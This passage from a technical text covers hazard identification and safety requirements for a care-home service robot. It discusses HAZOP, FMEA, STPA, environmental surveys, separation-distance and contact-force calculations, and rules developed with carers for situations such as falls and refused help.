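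The makers can also reduce the number of scenarios by changing the building. According to *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021), engineers usually deal with unexpected encounters by having people supervise the machine or by constraining its surroundings. A strip of opaque film on the glass door, at scanner height, costs a few pounds and is more dependable than using software to detect glass from faint reflections. A rail along the top of the stairs, a marked place for walking frames and a rule that the robot stays out of the lounge during visiting hours would each remove whole groups of scenarios.

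Such changes have limits where people live. Residents may not want their chairs moved to suit a machine, and a cleaner may peel off the film or leave a gate open. If the safety case relies on the film, someone has to inspect it, and the case needs a claim about that inspection. A building system can also miss temporary obstructions. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) use a university building's management system to slow delivery robots near blind corners. They point out that this works for corners formed by walls but not for one that appears when somebody leaves a bag against a desk.

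### Guidewords, broken parts and bad timing

Once the makers have defined the domain and scenarios, they can search them for hazards. One long-established method is the Hazard and Operability Study, or HAZOP, which comes from chemical plants. A team combines each flow in the design, such as a liquid, a force or a signal, with guidewords including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". The team drops combinations that make no sense. For each one that does, such as "less pressure" in a pipe, it records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any change the design needs.

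SHARD, a variant from the University of York, replaces these with guidewords for computer systems. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, adapted its definitions to services that a robot performs. Applied to the moment when the care-home robot's gripper lets go of a cup, they give the following:

| Guideword | What happens | Possible harm |
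|---|---|---|
| Omission | The gripper does not open | The resident tugs at the cup and spills the tea |
| Commission | The gripper opens while the robot is driving | The cup falls into somebody's lap |
| Early | It opens before the cup is on the table | The cup drops and splashes her hands |
| Late | It opens after the arm has begun to withdraw | The arm drags the cup over the edge |
| Value | It opens on time, but 3 cm too far to the left | The cup stands on a spoon and tips over |

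Applying guidewords to a model is a good way to find deviations from what the robot is supposed to do, including timing errors that a list of parts would not suggest. However, the results depend on what the model includes. If it leaves out dogs, for example, the analysis will not identify hazards involving them. Stefanakos and colleagues add that the analysis loses much of its value if engineers later build something different from the design they analysed.

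In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects up to the whole machine. For example, the gripper's force sensor might read zero, so that the gripper squeezes until the cup's lid pops off. FMEA requires a fairly detailed design, so engineers usually do it later than a HAZOP. Many teams then rank the failures by a risk priority number. Haggy, Philip and colleagues do this in *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations Using Failure Mode* for an assembly job that people share with a robot. The number is usually the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. This ranking can mislead, because a failure that could kill might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and rank below a nuisance that scores 3 × 7 × 5 = 105.

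Researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory used FMEA on the remote-controlled driving of a search-and-rescue robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues report that it gave a compact account of failures on both the robot's side and the operator's, such as a dead camera, a delayed signal, or an operator sending the robot somewhere its obstacle avoidance will not let it go. The researchers then wanted to calculate how much each cause contributed, but failure rates were much harder to get for software and human error than for hardware. FMEA therefore works well for broken sensors and motors, and the care-home robot needs it for its brakes, but it helps little with hazards that arise when every part is working, such as the robot spilling tea on someone.

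System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is meant for hazards of this kind. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it on the view that accidents often come from poor control of a whole system and do not need a broken part. For the care-home robot, a team would go through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a resident's injury, and the hazards that lead to them, such as the robot moving while somebody leans on it.
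2. Draw who or what controls what. A care assistant commands the robot through its screen, the robot's software commands the wheels and the arm, and signals come back to each of them.
3. Take each command and consider whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. For each harmful case, work out why the person or software might act that way, including wrong information about the state of the system.

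Suppose a green light on the robot means only that its route is clear. A care assistant thinks the robot has also checked for people holding on to it, and she presses "go" while a resident is steadying himself on its frame. He falls, although the screen, the software and the wheels have all worked. A careful team would find this case through steps 3 and 4. An FMEA would probably miss it, because an FMEA starts from a failed part and no part has failed here.

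Stefanakos and colleagues studied the hazards of MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. They mapped the procedure with clinicians, engineers and patient representatives, then used SHARD to find technical and procedural deviations and STPA to find unsafe control actions. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system. The team turned the hazards into requirements that make safety depend less on a person acting at the right moment. MammoBot is a research prototype, so there is no record of use that could show what the two analyses missed.

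Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, tried STPA on a robot that works alongside people and on an autonomous mobile robot, because practical examples and guidance were hard to find. They produced a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems and a more systematic way to structure some of the steps. They also report that applying the method to a new system differs from applying it to an existing one, and that a team needs to choose its vocabulary carefully. Both points would affect the care-home robot. If the analysis shows that the robot needs a sensor under the tray, adding one is easy at the drawing stage but expensive once the robot is built. And if one engineer uses "stop" to mean that the wheels halt and another uses it to mean that the power is off, they may agree on a safeguard that does not exist.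 The published list is a useful starting point, but a team that only copies it will miss the hazards it leaves out.

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) applied STPA to a collaborative arm on a mobile base, a machine closer to the care-home robot. It was a demonstration, so like the other robot studies it shows that engineers can use STPA on such machines, but not that STPA finds more hazards than other methods would. The University of Queensland's *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* does compare methods, though not for robots of this kind. It covers four methods and three cases, including driverless haul trucks. A version of FMEA suited equipment failures, STPA was good at finding gaps in the design of controls, and a traditional hazard workshop identified broad threats, so combining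 methods may work best. But mines keep untrained people out, so the comparison is little guide to how well these methods would find the hazards that visitors bring into a home.

### Encounters that have nothing to do with the task

The Bristol researchers noticed this gap while working on a design for a one-armed robot waiter, much like the robot in the care home. It would take an order, fetch the drink from a bar and deliver it. They wanted to find hazards to add to the list in ISO 13482, which was then a draft. Between April and June 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues held six sessions in which they applied the SHARD guidewords to parts of the robot's task.

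The sessions identified useful hazards. The arm might knock over other drinks, a weak grip might let a cup slip, and if the storage door failed to open, the arm could smash into it and leave sharp pieces on the floor. But the discussion kept moving away from the guidewords. The team could not say how serious a fast movement across the room would be without knowing what was in the way, since hitting a chair matters far less than hitting a child. The guidewords referred to the robot's internal functions, and the only outside things that came up were those already in its task description, which left out possibilities such as a guide dog or a hole in the floor.

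Dogramadzi and colleagues call these non-mission interactions, meaning encounters outside the robot's job that it must still get through without hurting anyone. They suspect that these make up most of what an autonomous robot has to handle. A driverless train meets few of them because its builders fence the track. The researchers also warn that a set of guidewords that looks complete can mislead a manufacturer into thinking its own list is complete.

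Their remedy was a new method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which they recommend doing before the analysis of internal failures. The team goes through the surroundings by category, whether or not the items have anything to do with the task:

| Category | Subdivisions | Examples in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the environment | Areas, surfaces, fixed features, ambient conditions, anything else | Dining room, wet vinyl, mirror, low sun |
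| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces and volumes | Lamp, cable, spilt soup, wheelchair |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, people | Automatic floor cleaner, dog, visiting child |

For each item, the team records how the robot would interact with it, how that could go wrong, what would follow and what could prevent it. The scheme classifies objects by the shape a robot's sensors might register, which can be a point, a line, a surface or a volume. Since every object should appear as one of these, the scheme is meant to cover even objects nobody has thought of yet.

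The first outsiders tried the method at a workshop in September 2011. A group of four analysed the robot waiter in less than two hours and soon found hazards that the earlier sessions had not, such as the robot slipping on spilt water or toppling onto someone at a doorstep. Another group analysed the search-and-rescue robot, but nobody knew enough about rescue work to be confident about the hazards. Participants said the method made them consider new issues. However, one session became rather chaotic, and participants needed help from the method's inventors, left one column of the form unused and wanted clearer instructions about the order of work.

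In 2012 a master's student used the method on the care-home guide robot mentioned above. Residents would rest a hand on this robot as it led them. The worksheet for a single item, a staircase, listed the danger that the robot might fail to notice the stairs, fall down them and hit somebody. The proposed measures included a baby gate, a sensor pointing at the floor and a warning to users. The student drew up the list by brainstorming and did not survey a care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues say a commercial product would need such a survey, and a team with experience of the place.

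These trials suggest only that the categories get people to think about things outside the task. Different people analysed the waiter with each method, and they had very different amounts of time, so the trials cannot show how many hazards each method misses. By 2021 Harper and Caleb-Solly had applied the new method only to small or partial problems, and most participants in their workshops were robotics researchers and students. They also acknowledge that nobody has derived the guidewords from first principles, so there is no proof that the set is complete.

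Even with a complete set of categories, people still have to think of the examples. The student's list has cables under linear obstacles and dogs under animals, but it omits dog leads. A care assistant who had tripped over a lead would have added it quickly, which is a good reason to include care assistants when identifying hazards.

### One decision in a corridor

SACE has developers break each scenario into steps and separate understanding from deciding, because a list of things the robot may meet does not show how it will respond to them. For example, the robot must first understand whether a person is in the corridor, which has a yes-or-no answer, and then decide whether to slow down for her. For each decision, the developers compare the actual situation with the situation as represented in the robot's software, which SACE calls the belief state, and write down the outcome of every option.

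Suppose that the care-home robot is carrying lunch along a corridor and its path takes it towards a resident with a walking frame. The table gives the four options that SACE lists for an object in the robot's path, with outcomes worked out for this case:

| Robot's choice | Resident there, robot detects her | Resident there, robot misses her | Nobody there, robot detects somebody | Nobody there, nobody detected |
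|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision, probable fall | Collision, probable fall | No harm this time, but the software has ignored a person it registered | Safe |
| Continue more slowly | Gentler collision, possible fall | Gentler collision, if it slows for another reason | Safe, lunch is late | Safe, lunch is late |
| Steer around | Safe if there is room; may startle her | It has no reason to choose this | May swerve into a resident seated by the wall | It has no reason to choose this |
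| Stop and wait | No collision; tea may spill, corridor may be blocked | It avoids her only if it stops for another reason | Tea may spill, and a person behind may walk into the robot | Corridor may be blocked |

The developers then describe each dangerous result as a hazardous scenario, a combination of a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision that can lead to harm. An example from this table is "the robot is carrying lunch along the corridor, a resident is in its path, and it continues at the same speed". Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of this description because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. Bad planning software could produce the same decision even with perfect information. Severity also depends on the surroundings. In their examples, a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make a collision worse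 by making the brakes less effective.

Osborne and colleagues tested an earlier form of this analysis on robots that deliver small packages in a three-storey university building. For a robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path, they worked through 14 combinations, including false detections. Across the whole task, the analysis and a HAZOP aimed at the dangerous decisions produced 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building's management system. They then did a full HAZOP of the same task, which ran to 834 lines and added no further requirements for the robots.

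This is good evidence that developers can save effort by looking at decisions first, but weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are enough. Both analyses used the same diagrams of the robot's task, so both would have missed anything the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues say that their approach needs a complete description of the domain, and that they had tried it on only one robot system in a controllable building.

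In the bottom row of the corridor table, Osborne and colleagues rate stopping as "safe but inefficient" for a robot that correctly detects the blind corner and object. SACE's table for a robot with an object in its path lists a "possible obstruction hazard" for the same choice. The second rating is right for a care home, where a stopped robot could block people leaving during a fire alarm.

Suppose the fire alarm sounds at lunchtime, while the robot is in the middle of a 1.8 m wide corridor. The first resident to come out of her room is in its path, so it stops. The robot is 0.6 m wide and leaves 0.6 m on each side, too little for a wheelchair about 0.7 m wide. More people arrive behind her, so someone is always close to the robot and it keeps waiting for a clear path. If its wheels are locked and the coefficient of friction is 0.6, a care assistant needs a force of about 350 newtons to push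 the 60 kg robot aside, roughly the effort of lifting 36 kg. If the robot has stopped in a fire doorway, it also holds open a door that should be keeping smoke out.

An FMEA would not identify this hazard, because the stop function has worked perfectly and no part has failed. STPA could reveal it when the team considers a stop that lasts too long, and an environmental survey might if someone lists fire alarms. In SACE's form, the scenario is "the robot is carrying lunch along the corridor, the fire alarm is sounding and residents are leaving that way, and it stops and waits". Once the scenario is on the list, the makers can look for a better minimum-risk state than standing still.

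Keeping the robot close to one wall would leave a gap of 1.2 m, enough for the wheelchair. But a chair 0.6 m deep against the opposite wall would reduce the gap to 0.6 m again. Residents of this home sit in the corridor after lunch, so the makers would have to consider the chairs and the alarm together.

### When the list is long enough

No method can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that the robot's working life and surroundings have no definite boundary, so analysts can classify the types of hazard but cannot enumerate every instance. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that a numerical safety target is wrong if it rests on an incomplete set of hazards. For example, the failure rate calculated earlier for the care-home robot's stop function assumed that the danger was a failed stop, so it omits deaths caused by the robot stopping as intended and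 blocking someone's way out.

A safety case therefore has to make the weaker claim that the makers have identified the hazardous scenarios sufficiently for the proposed use. UK law gives some idea of what counts as sufficient. Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest that the makers cannot call a hazard unforeseeable if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have found it. They add that the evidence must be objective and cannot rest on the personal qualities of the people who did the work. SACE allows review by an independent, suitably qualified person, but the safety case should then include the reviewer's worksheets and objections, not only a signature and a list of qualifications.

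If two teams look for hazards independently, the makers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many hazardous scenarios both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 60 scenarios and the other finds 50, of which 40 are the same. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches gives a total of 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five are probably missing. If only 20 were the same, the estimate would be 150, and the teams would have found 90, or 60%. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to find the same things, so the true number missing is usually higher than the estimate. It helps if one team consists of people with different training, such as care assistants and a fire officer.

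Incident records show hazards that people failed to foresee. The Macao case would add being startled to the list, and the Chengdu case would add a robot leaving its path among a crowd. The home's own accident book, though it involves no robots, is at least as useful because it shows where residents fell and what they were holding on to. Such records over-represent events that led to an injury, and staff may not write down near misses.

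Before the robot starts serving tea, its makers could push a trolley carrying its sensors around the home and record what it meets. Suppose the trolley has 2,000 encounters in two weeks, and 14 kinds of encounter occur exactly once. A standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind at about 14 in 2,000, or 0.7%. At 143 encounters a day, the robot would meet something new about once a day. Most of these new encounters will be harmless, but an assessor learns much more from this estimate than from the length of the survey. The estimate applies only to the conditions in the survey, so one based on two weeks in June would not account for Christmas decorations.

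Simulation can add combinations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes using simulated people as adversaries to search for human behaviour that leads to danger. Such a search might find a resident who reverses her wheelchair just as the robot begins to pass, but it will not find the dog's lead unless somebody has put leads into the simulation. Harper and Caleb-Solly also note that when a rare event never appears in a simulation, nobody can tell whether it is truly rare or the simulator is wrong.

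A reviewer can often recognise an incomplete hazard list without repeating the analysis. If nearly every entry begins with a failed sensor or motor, the makers have probably done little beyond an FMEA. If "person" appears as a single entry, or stopping always counts as safe, they have not thought hard about this home. It is also a warning sign if the list has no entries for cleaning, visitors or alarms, or did not change after the first site visit. The worksheets should also include combinations that the team examined and judged harmless, because a reviewer cannot tell from the dangerous ones alone what else the team considered.

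The reviewer could then take the last 20 entries in the home's accident book and imagine the robot nearby each time. One entry might describe a resident who slid off her chair and lay on the floor until a care assistant found her. If the list has no scenario in which the robot comes round a corner while someone is lying on the floor, the makers should study the corridor again before they write any requirements.

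## Writing requirements for safe behaviour in places that cannot be fully specified

Once the makers have a list of hazardous scenarios, they must decide what the robot should do in each one. A safety requirement states this precisely enough for engineers to implement it and for a tester to tell whether the robot complies. The makers of the care-home robot can write fairly good requirements for the danger of driving into someone, because they can measure distances, speeds and forces. It is much harder to write requirements for what the robot should do when a resident falls against it or refuses its help.

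### Sentences a tester can check

Hawkins and colleagues suggest a few fixed sentence patterns taken from existing practice in writing requirements. The word "shall" marks what is binding.

| Pattern | When it applies | Example for the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shall … | Always | The robot shall travel no faster than 0.8 m/s |
| When …, the robot shall … | After an event | When the fire alarm sounds, the robot shall leave a passage at least 1 m wide within 20 seconds |
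| While …, the robot shall … | During a state | While it is carrying a hot drink, the robot shall stay out of the lounge |
| If …, then the robot shall … | After a fault or another unwanted event | If it can no longer detect obstacles, then the robot shall stop within 0.4 m |
| Where …, the robot shall … | Only on models with a certain feature | Where it has a heated compartment, the robot shall keep the outside of the compartment below 43 °C |

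In one scenario, a robot carrying lunch along a corridor continues at the same speed with a resident in its path. A first attempt at a requirement might be "The robot shall take care around residents", but nobody can test that. Combining two of the patterns gives a testable requirement: "While the robot is moving, when a person comes within 1.5 m of it, the robot shall stop before it touches her." A tester can pull a dummy out of a doorway at walking pace and measure the remaining gap.

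The terms in this sentence still need definitions. "Person" has to include someone lying on the floor, "stop" has to mean the wheels and the arm are both still, and the 1.5 m has to be measured from the nearest part of the robot, including a tray that sticks out. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a project dictionary for such terms, because the patterns only prevent unclear grammar.

They also want top-level requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the robot. A requirement that the laser scanner detect every object 20 cm above the floor would be easier to test, but a robot could meet it and still drive over a hand. Engineers write requirements for the scanner and brakes later, when they have a design and can work out what each part must do for the robot to stop in time.

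### How far away the robot must stay

The figure of 1.5 m comes from a calculation that engineers use for industrial robots. The separation distance is the gap between robot and person that lets the robot stop before they touch. During the reaction time *t*, the brakes are not yet working and the robot continues at its speed *v*. It then brakes with deceleration *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) metres. Meanwhile the person may be walking towards it at speed *h*. With a margin *c* for sensing errors, the distance is

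*S* = *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *c*

The table uses a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.8 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is still | 0.96 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.16 m | 0.06 m |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | 0.16 m | 0.02 m |
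| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.48 m | 0.84 m |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 calls this method speed and separation monitoring, and its result the protective separation distance. The formula comes from the earlier specification ISO/TS 15066 and is now in a binding annex of the standard, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The usual version splits the margin into three parts. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists them as an intrusion distance and two allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The intrusion distance covers how far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it.

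ISO excludes places where "the public or non-working adults have access" from this standard. The makers of the care-home robot can still use the formula, but they cannot cite the standard as proof that their numbers suit a care home.

The formula is difficult to apply in a corridor. In a corridor 2 m wide, with the robot against one wall and a person 0.5 m wide against the other, the gap between them is at most 0.9 m. At 0.8 m/s the robot needs a gap of 1.48 m, so it cannot pass the person. At 0.3 m/s it needs 0.84 m and can pass. Solving the formula for *v* gives a top passing speed of 0.35 m/s. If there are people in the corridor throughout lunch, a 40 m trip at that speed takes nearly two minutes instead of 50 seconds.

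A chair 0.6 m deep along the opposite wall would reduce the gap to 0.3 m. The robot could not then pass people at any speed, because it needs 0.52 m even when barely moving, so it has to stop and let them walk past. The requirement should therefore replace the fixed 1.5 m with "the separation distance for its current speed", and a separate requirement should state what the robot does when it cannot pass.

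The result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. A resident with a walking frame might move at 0.5 m/s, which reduces the distance required at full speed to 0.82 m and would let the robot pass without slowing down. For a visiting child who runs at 3 m/s, the distance rises to 2.32 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 m/s, half the speed in the table above, because of the size of its workspace. The makers will also be tempted to choose a low figure, so an assessor should ask whose walking speeds they measured.

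A cautious figure also reduces how much work a robot gets done. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) simulated an industrial arm working near a person for just over four hours. With the usual method and an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. A controller that also used the person's measured acceleration, and let the arm leave its path, completed 994. Much of that gain came from dodging, which a 0.6 m robot can hardly do in a corridor. The controller also assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, which won't be true if a resident stumbles.

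The formula also requires the robot to detect the person early enough. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes systems in which sensors outside the robot watch the whole workcell. The care-home robot carries its own sensors and cannot see through a bedroom wall. If a resident steps out half a metre ahead of it, she is already inside the separation distance when the robot first detects her. Slowing down near doors makes this less dangerous, but the makers must assume that the robot will sometimes touch someone.

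### When the robot may touch people

The standard's second method, power and force limiting, permits contact if it is gentle enough. It distinguishes clamping, where a body part is trapped, from a brief knock after which the person can recoil. People can generally tolerate more force from a knock than from clamping.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does for a robot arm. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. Compressing it until the force reaches the limit *F* takes energy *F*²/(2*k*). A collision at relative speed *v* supplies ½*μv*², where *μ* combines the robot's mass *m*₁ and the person's mass *m*₂ (1/*μ* = 1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂). Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit, *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

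Suppose the limit on brief force to a shin is 260 N and the shin's stiffness is 60,000 N/m. If the 60 kg robot hits a person who weighs 75 kg, the permitted speed is 0.18 m/s. For a resident who weighs 45 kg, the formula permits a higher speed, 0.21 m/s, because she is easier to push away, but that push could make her fall.

The published force limits have a similar gap. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a blunt plunger, 14 mm square, against 29 points on the bodies of about 100 people, who pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The results went into ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard keeps the limits for 29 body regions in an advisory annex and now requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures.

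The limits for knocks had a weaker basis, because they came from older literature that nobody had verified by experiment. To fill this gap, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg tested 112 people with a pendulum and a plunger. Their paper, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, reports that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. It proposes limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds for a group that was 70% male, so about three in four people in such a group would already feel slight pain at the limit. The researchers expect injury to begin at roughly three times the force that first causes pain, so these limits are cautious for a healthy worker.

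But the participants were all aged 16 to 67, and doctors had excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications, so the study left out young children and most care-home residents. The makers also cannot assume that a fragile person will feel pain sooner. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* compared adults aged 50 to 70 with adults in their early twenties. The older group was no more sensitive to pressure at the leg or wrist, and the younger group was more sensitive at the neck. A ninety-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones may therefore be injured before she feels much pain.

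The pain experiments also could not show who would lose their balance, because the researchers held each body part in place with straps and cushions. Crash tests are more informative about this. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into dummies of an adult and a small child. The robot weighed 60 kg, the same as the care-home robot, or 133 kg with a dummy rider. At 1 m/s the heavier version had an estimated 7.7% chance of breaking an adult's shin bone, and people over 70 would face 1.7 to 1.9 times the risk. The care-home robot is lighter and slower, but a resident walking towards it at 0.5 m/s would raise the collision speed to 1.3 m/s.

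Hitting the floor was often worse for the dummies than the collision. The fall would probably have caused a serious head injury in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell, and in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy. These predicted injuries occurred at both low and high collision speeds. A dummy does not try to keep its balance, so the tests cannot show how often a knock would make a real person fall. Paez-Granados and Billard also calculated that a blow to the head of a child under 18 kg could cause concussion at 0.15 m/s. Their crash tests did not assess internal head injuries, so the tests could not confirm this.

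The pain limits are a reasonable starting point for a padded gripper that brushes a seated resident's hand. For the moving base, the makers need a separate limit on how hard it may push a standing person, based on research into balance in frail people. Until they have one, the robot should stop before contact wherever it can.

### Tea, knives and falling residents

Some dangers have little to do with how close the robot is or how hard it pushes. The arm has to come well inside any separation distance to put a cup on a resident's table, and it can stay below every force limit while holding 200 ml of hot tea above her lap. The makers could write the requirement, "The robot shall not hold a hot drink above a person." This requirement is testable and mostly sensible, but a resident in a reclining chair may use a table that swings across her knees, so the only place for her cup is above her lap.

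A robot carrying a knife on the lunch tray can be dangerous even if it moves gently. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, asked a 2016 conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. The contact limits do not cover blades, because they apply only to blunt and slightly sharp surfaces.

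Suppose the knife slides off the tray in the corridor. If the robot drives on, a resident may step on the knife or pick it up. If the robot reaches down for it, its arm is at ankle height where people are walking. If it waits beside the knife and calls for staff, it blocks part of the corridor. Waiting is probably best on a quiet afternoon, but it is a poor choice during a fire alarm.

Requiring a robot to keep its distance from people becomes dangerous when someone is falling. *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* (Shishov, Komisar and colleagues, 2024) analysed videos of 1,759 falls by 584 residents in the dining rooms, lounges and corridors of two Canadian care homes. In 60% of the falls, the resident touched something other than the floor on the way down. In about a third, the resident deliberately grabbed or braced against an object, most often a chair, wheelchair or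 couch. Losing the support of an object, such as a chair or walking frame, contributed to 7% of the falls.

Some residents will therefore reach for the robot. If it backs away to restore the separation distance, it removes the support just when the resident needs it. It would usually do better to lock its wheels, pull in its arm and stay still, so that they have something heavy to hold. But residents also hit their heads on objects in about 16% of the falls, so a heavy robot with hard edges could make the fall worse. The makers can pad the edges and require the robot to stay still when someone leans on it, but they cannot promise that this is right for every fall.

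### Why rules conflict and exceptions multiply

Nobody could test a requirement that the robot do no harm, because a tester would need to know which harms count, how long afterwards to look for them, and whether the robot or something else caused them. A robot that never left its charger would also pass many such tests, but it would not deliver the residents' lunch. Even careful authors use vague words when the right behaviour depends on the situation. Hawkins and colleagues give the example that an insulin pump's alarms shall not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive-care nurses, which leaves the tester to decide what is necessary.

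More precise requirements can contradict each other. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of a cup of tea by about 12 degrees. In a cup 8 cm across, the tea rises about 8 mm at the rim, and a sudden stop can make it slosh to twice that height, enough to spill from a cup filled to 1 cm below the rim. Halving the deceleration would keep the tea in the cup but increase the separation distance at 0.8 m/s from 1.48 to 2.28 m. "Stop before touching anyone" and "do not spill" are both reasonable requirements, but the robot cannot always meet both when someone steps out in front of it. The lidded cups that the makers already need under ALARP solve most of this conflict, but the makers will find other conflicts only by comparing their requirements.

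The number of such comparisons grows quickly with the number of requirements. The 32 requirements that Osborne and colleagues wrote for their delivery robots make 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Software can check the pairs if the makers write the requirements in a formal language, but only for situations that the language can describe.

Adding an exception for each awkward case doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a robot should keep away from people except when handing over a cup. If the resident is asleep, it should leave the cup on the table instead, unless the table is across her lap. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make over a million. The robot also has to detect each condition, and it will sometimes be wrong about whether she is asleep. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti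 and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and adds that this makes it hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient.

### Asking carers and clinicians for the rules

Engineers are badly placed to decide whether a robot should call for help when a resident tells it not to. One remedy is to develop rules with people who understand such situations, such as ethicists, lawyers, clinicians, carers and users. They start from a principle such as autonomy, look for something observable that can represent it, such as whether the person agrees, and then write a rule with any exceptions. Researchers call these SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules govern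 how a robot responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals.

Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to a prototype home-care robot. Researchers chose the robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not make it for a period of time.

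Automated checks found two faults in the rules. If the smoke alarm sounds shortly after a fallen person has refused help, one rule requires the robot to call for help and the other forbids it. An unconscious person also cannot agree to a call, so the robot would never call for the person who needs help most. The revised rule shortens the ban on calling to one minute and applies it only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising an answer.

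These errors are serious, and it is much better to find them on paper than in somebody's home. A similar check on a model of the robot's software found that one design would finish fetching cooking ingredients before dealing with a fall, and so would call for help too late. This is good evidence that the method can find contradictions and delays, but the published example has only three rules and does not show that the method makes residents safer.

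The revision also means that a resident's refusal now delays the call by only a minute, after which the rules neither require nor forbid it. Carers who wanted to protect her right to refuse may not have intended this. Her answer may also be hard to interpret. Among the filmed falls for which Shishov and colleagues had medical records, 79% involved residents with moderate to very severe cognitive impairment. A care assistant who knows the resident can often tell whether "leave me alone" is a considered refusal or a sign of confusion, but the rule treats both the same way.

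The method takes a lot of skilled people's time. Calinescu and colleagues accept that a project may have to stop if the participants cannot agree on the rules or the robot would need abilities that nobody can build. They also report that participants without technical training often propose infeasible requirements, while engineers overlook the finer points of a social situation. New abilities can also create new problems. For example, a camera that detects falls also watches people in their rooms. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate the rules into logic that standard software can process, but still consider an ethical review of the whole system essential.

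For the care-home robot, the method is worth the effort for a few questions about values, such as refusals, privacy and when to wake someone, but it would be a poor way to set a braking distance.

### Giving the robot less to do

The makers can avoid some difficult requirements by narrowing the task. If staff lay the cutlery in advance, the robot never carries a knife. If it delivers drinks only to a fixed shelf by each door, its arm never reaches over someone's lap. Unlike a list of exceptions, each restriction also removes scenarios that the makers have not thought of, as a change to the building does.

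A restriction can also be temporary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions in which the robot may work after a fault or in difficult circumstances. Their example is a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place. The care-home robot could carry only cold food while the corridor floor is wet. A robot can also keep the same domain but lose an ability, for instance by driving only with its arm folded.

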